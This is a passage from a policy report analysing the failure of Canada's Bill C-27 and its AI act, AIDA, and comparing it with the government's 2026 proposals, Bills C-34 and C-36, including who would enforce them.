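Sookman wanted existing regulators to handle most AI regulation, in what he called a "hub and spoke" model. He argued that if Health Canada needed expertise in AI, the government should build it there, since Health Canada already understood medical devices. He made the same case for banking supervisors and human rights commissions. The amendments allowed the commissioner to assist such bodies and exchange information with them, but gave them no new power to regulate AI. Sookman's proposal would also have eased Witzel's concern about ISED, although he mainly wanted to avoid duplication and excessive regulation.

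His model also has a weakness, because a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious sector and some regulator would still have to take charge of it. He conceded that existing agencies might lack the expertise to examine AI during development, and asked for investment in them. Investing in them is reasonable, but it would probably have been slow.

Anna Artyushina criticized the plans from the opposite side in "Proposed Changes to Canada's Bill C-27 Do Little to Mitigate AI Harms", which CIGI published on 9 November 2023. She argued that vendors would still police themselves and that people harmed by AI would have no redress. She wrote before the full text of the amendments came out, and it only partly addressed her first point. The commissioner could test a system and reject a company's classification of it, but no outsider had to examine a high-impact system before release. Her second point still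 holds because the amendments created no complaint procedure for individuals, and letting "users" comment on a loan system might help the bank's staff more than a rejected applicant.

Sookman quoted another CIGI article, in which Bianca Wylie and Martin McDonald called AIDA "so weak" that the government should stop it entirely. He objected largely that the bill was too strong, but he agreed with them that the government had rushed it. Sookman (2024) recommended that Canada wait and follow its larger trading partners.

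Champagne argued in his covering letter that delay would leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more years". He wrote that once the technology had spread through society, it would be difficult to change people's expectations or deal with harms that had already occurred. He added that uncertainty about the rules would put off investors. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a member of the government's AI advisory council, supported him. Hadfield (2023), in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, called AIDA crucial and urged Parliament to enact it soon.

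The minister was right that waiting had a downside, but "unregulated" was too strong. In the guide attached to the same letter, ISED said that other frameworks, including privacy and human rights law, already covered the listed activities "to some degree". Passing the bill quickly would not have brought protection quickly either, since the government had planned on about two years to prepare the first regulations. That wait gave Parliament a reason to start early, but it also meant that a few more months spent on the text would have added fairly little to the total delay.

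Neither side offered much evidence about investment. Champagne gave none in his letter. Sookman suggested that Britain's reluctance to legislate might explain why Microsoft planned to spend £2.5 billion on data centres there rather than in the EU, but a single investment can have many causes.

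## The end of the bill and what Canada has proposed since

INDU worked on Bill C-27 during 2024 but did not finish it. In the spring, the committee moved from hearing witnesses to voting on the bill clause by clause. Committees normally take clauses in order, and AIDA came last in the bill, so MPs had to get through the two privacy measures before they could vote on Champagne's changes to AIDA.

Those changes had meanwhile drawn new criticism. ITIF's *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), from a technology think tank in Washington, urged caution because AI adoption among Canadian organizations was already low. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the Proposed AIDA Amendments in Canada* complained that the government had made significant changes without consulting anyone first, and warned of risks to free expression and privacy. In April the Canadian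 Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) joined a call to withdraw AIDA from the bill. In June Sookman objected that the amendments contained many requirements "never even hinted at" in 2022, and that AIDA gave ISED's officials too much power.

From late September the House of Commons passed little legislation because a dispute over documents about a federal green-technology fund took up most of its time until the December break. Even if INDU had finished with the bill that autumn, the House might not have got to it.

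### Why prorogation ended the bill

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his party had chosen a new leader. At his request, the governor general prorogued Parliament until 24 March.

A government bill lapses if it hasn't passed every stage in both houses by the end of the session. C-27 was still in committee when prorogation ended the session. It had yet to go through report stage, where the whole House can amend a bill again, and a final vote at third reading, and then start over in the Senate. Another 25 bills lapsed at the same time.

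The bill lapsed in January but could still have been revived, because the House can vote at the start of a new session to bring back a government bill at the stage it had reached. But on 23 March, a day before Parliament was due back, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election. That dissolved Parliament, so any later AI act would have to start again as a new bill. This may be why the law firm Osler writes that AIDA died when Parliament "dissolved".

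### How far AIDA's own faults were to blame

Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber, of McGill University, blame the bill's death more on the act itself than on its timing. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, they describe AIDA as a series of missed opportunities "that so delayed the Act that it died". They identify four problems: AIDA relied on public trust in the digital economy, ISED both regulated and promoted AI, the government consulted too little, and the act left out workers' rights. They also say that steady criticism from civil society, business and academia delayed the bill.

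Delay helps explain why C-27 lapsed, since an act passed in 2023 could not have lapsed in 2025. The bill was almost 31 months old at prorogation and had spent about 20 of those months in committee. But the other 25 bills lapsed too, whatever their merits. C-27 might have passed if Trudeau had stayed, but an election was due by October 2025, so it would have had perhaps nine months to clear the remaining stages in a House where his party had no majority.

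It is harder to show that the four problems caused the delay. The evidence is strongest for the problem with consultation. Champagne had pointed to more than 300 meetings on the bill, but Brandusescu and Sieber cite an analysis by Andrew Clement that found only nine were with members of civil society. Groups with little access to the ministry had good reason to take their complaints to INDU instead. The minister then proposed amendments in response to criticism, which gave the committee more to study.

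ISED's double role also drew regular criticism, and Brandusescu and Sieber cite Witzel's 2022 writing on it. They go further than her question about impartiality and write that such roles "inevitably favour promotion", with nuclear regulation as their main example. Either criticism could have reduced support for the bill, but neither shows how much time the bill lost.

The argument is weakest on workers' rights. The article makes a fair case that AIDA did little for gig workers, or for people in poorer countries who moderate the data used to train AI, but it does not show that this omission delayed the bill. Adding such protections could well have slowed the bill further, because many businesses already thought AIDA too strict.

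Some of the delay had more to do with how the government managed the bill. Champagne supplied the full text of his amendments more than 17 months after introducing it. The government also kept AIDA and the privacy acts together, although many critics wanted AIDA taken out. According to Brandusescu and Sieber, the other parties and industry supported parts of the privacy reform, but it still lapsed. Separating AIDA from the privacy acts would have removed one source of delay but would not have guaranteed success. A 2020 privacy bill with no AI act attached also died before Parliament could pass it, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026).

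A proper consultation before June 2022 might have shortened the committee stage, but it would also have delayed the bill's introduction. Brandusescu and Sieber accept that broad participation takes time. AIDA's faults help explain why it was still in committee at the end of 2024, but not why the session ended when it did.

In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, which CIGI published in June 2026, Stevenson and da Mota, by contrast, call the pause after the bill's end useful. They argue that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow Canadian rules, and that more than 98 percent of its technology firms are small or micro-sized and poorly placed to handle another set of requirements. They would rather Canada arranged for countries to recognize each other's assessments, so that a company whose system passed in one market would not have to repeat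 the assessment in another. They still want domestic rules in particular areas, such as banking and online harms.

Their point about small firms is reasonable, but one of their figures does not support it. Only a third of the high-potential start-ups that Canadians launched in 2024 kept their headquarters in Canada. AIDA cannot have driven the others away because it never took effect, so the figure is weak evidence of what a Canadian AI act would do.

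Witzel does not appear to have published anything about the bill's end or the proposals that followed, so there is no basis for attributing this or any other view on the subject to her.

### What the government has proposed instead

As of early December 2026, Canada still has no general AI law. The government has published a strategy, introduced two bills that would share a new regulator, and consulted on transparency.

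The federal government released its AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, according to UBC News' *UBC experts on the federal government's AI strategy* (2026). The strategy by itself places no legal duties on companies. Stevenson and da Mota describe privacy and online safety laws as one of its major pillars, and the government introduced a bill on each within two weeks.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is the further along of the two. The Government of Canada (2026) introduced it on 10 June. It would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots and ban social media accounts for children under 16. After several days of debate in October, it went to the House of Commons heritage committee. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November.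 The culture minister, Marc Miller, defended the bill before the committee in late November. The title of MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) suggests that the bill may be amended.

Bill C-36 followed on 15 June and would replace the federal privacy law for businesses. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, introduced it. The bill's official record, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), listed no second-reading debate as of late July. The bill was still a proposal in mid-September, when Solomon promoted the planned regulator at a conference in Montréal.

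ISED's consultation on AI transparency closed on 22 September. Unlike with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the government consulted the public before writing a bill. Geist's submission proposed a separate statute that would make AI companies publish their safety policies, including how they escalate dangerous cases. Companies would also have to disclose the works in their training data and report each year on government and police demands for user data (Geist, 2026, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*).

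Witzel's two points about the 2022 text, its unfinished definition and its enforcer's impartiality, are also useful for assessing these proposals. She is not known to have applied them to the proposals herself, so the comparison below is this report's.

### Which systems the proposals cover

Neither the strategy nor the consultation defines a class of regulated systems or has legal force. The two bills do better than AIDA's original text at defining what they regulate, though both are much narrower in scope.

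C-36 has no equivalent of AIDA, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out. It covers AI through its rules on personal information. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), organizations would have to disclose their use of automated decision systems, as they would have under C-27's privacy provisions. Canadian Government Executive, a public-sector magazine, describes the requirements as applying to "significant matters affecting individuals". Because the duty depends on how a decision affects a person, nobody would have to wait for a list of high-impact systems, but companies would still have to judge what counts as significant.

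The three cases from Witzel's 2024 interview give an idea of how that might work:

- The bank's loan model uses personal information, and a loan matters a good deal to the person who applies. The bank would almost certainly have to disclose the model.
- A streaming service also uses personal information to recommend films. It could argue that a recommendation is not significant, which was roughly Witzel's own view of Netflix.
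- PolyML's welding model makes no decision about anyone, so the bill should not affect it.

A duty to disclose is also lighter than the duties in the 2023 amendments. An applicant might learn that a machine had scored her even though no one had checked the scores for bias.

The government says C-36 would give people more control over their information, including a right to ask companies to delete it, and so more confidence in AI tools. It presents the bill as a way to stop "surveillance pricing", in which companies use what they know about a customer to set a price. The CCLA replied within a day that many of these benefits, including deletion and the ban on some surveillance pricing, restate protections that have been in federal privacy law for more than 25 years. It also said the bill fails to deal meaningfully with well-documented harms from AI. The first criticism is weaker than it sounds,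 because the current privacy regulator cannot impose fines, and fines may make existing rights more effective. The second is harder to answer as long as the bill does little about biased models beyond making companies disclose them.

Any benefit may also be slow to arrive. Geist thinks C-36 unlikely to improve transparency about automated decisions before at least 2030.

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes a bill that would cover social media and AI chatbot services and target seven types of harmful content. These services would have to identify risks, take measures against some of them and submit safety plans that the public could read. The bill would therefore impose some duties on general-purpose chatbots, as the 2023 amendments would have. It would impose none on a bank's loan model or an employer's hiring software.

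However, Geist counts dozens of key issues that C-34 leaves to future regulations. One MP defended this by saying that a bill covering them all would be 1,500 pages long, a claim Geist finds implausible. Geist's complaint resembles Scassa's about AIDA, but it is less serious because MPs can at least see which kinds of service they are voting to regulate.

The rule on synthetic content shows how the government's approach has changed. The 2023 amendments would have required suppliers of general-purpose systems to make their output, including text, recognizable as AI-generated. C-34 would put the duty on social media companies instead. They would have to label audio or visual material that AI has generated or a machine has altered, if people could mistake it for something real (privacylawyer.ca, 2026).

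One advantage of this rule is that a platform would have to label a fake video even if its maker had used a foreign tool whose developer ignored Canadian law. But the platform would first have to recognize the video as fake, possibly without a watermark. The rule would not help someone who receives a phone call from a cloned voice or reads an invented news story. Geist also concludes that it does not fully solve the problem of misleading content.

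### Who would enforce them

Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission of Canada, and Bill C-36 would make it responsible for private-sector privacy, which the Privacy Commissioner now oversees.

Solomon calls the commission "a regulator with teeth" and says in BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026) that it could punish abusive technology companies "with billions of dollars in fines". The commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, the same figures as AIDA's maximum for ordinary breaches. A $2 billion penalty would require revenue of about $67 billion, so only the very largest companies could face fines of the size Solomon describes. These powers would still be a real improvement on those of the present privacy regulator, but they don't guarantee that the commission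 would be willing to use them against a company the government wanted to attract.

The campaign group OpenMedia doubts that the commission would be independent enough. Its *Fix Bill C-36* objects that cabinet would appoint the commission, a single member would handle privacy, and the body would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting foreign AI investors. Witzel had a similar worry about ISED, though the minister is different. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes how the group asked the heritage committee in November to strengthen the commission's independence. Collins (2026), in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*, quotes Rachael Thomas, a Conservative opposition MP, as seeing "big questions" about how much authority the commission would have.

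The design is better than AIDA's in one respect, because a separate commission would enforce the law, rather than an official inside the ministry. Appointment by cabinet does not prove that the commission would lack independence, since cabinet also appoints the Commissioner of Competition, who is independent. "Reports to" can mean that a regulator takes instructions from a minister, or only that it sends its annual report to Parliament through one. The commission's independence depends more on whether Solomon could direct an investigation, control the budget or remove members he disagreed with. OpenMedia's campaign page gives reasonable grounds for concern but does not prove that he could.

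For privacy, though, the change looks like a step back. The Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament and does not answer to a minister. Tessono and colleagues had wanted to strengthen that office, but the government has chosen to give new enforcement powers to someone else. It could have kept the existing commissioner and added the fines, and the size of the penalties is not a reason to reject that option.

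C-36, the privacy bill, also depends on C-34, which would set up the commission that enforces it. If the heritage committee changes the commission's setup, that will affect who polices automated decisions under C-36, and if C-34 fails, C-36 will probably need a different enforcer.
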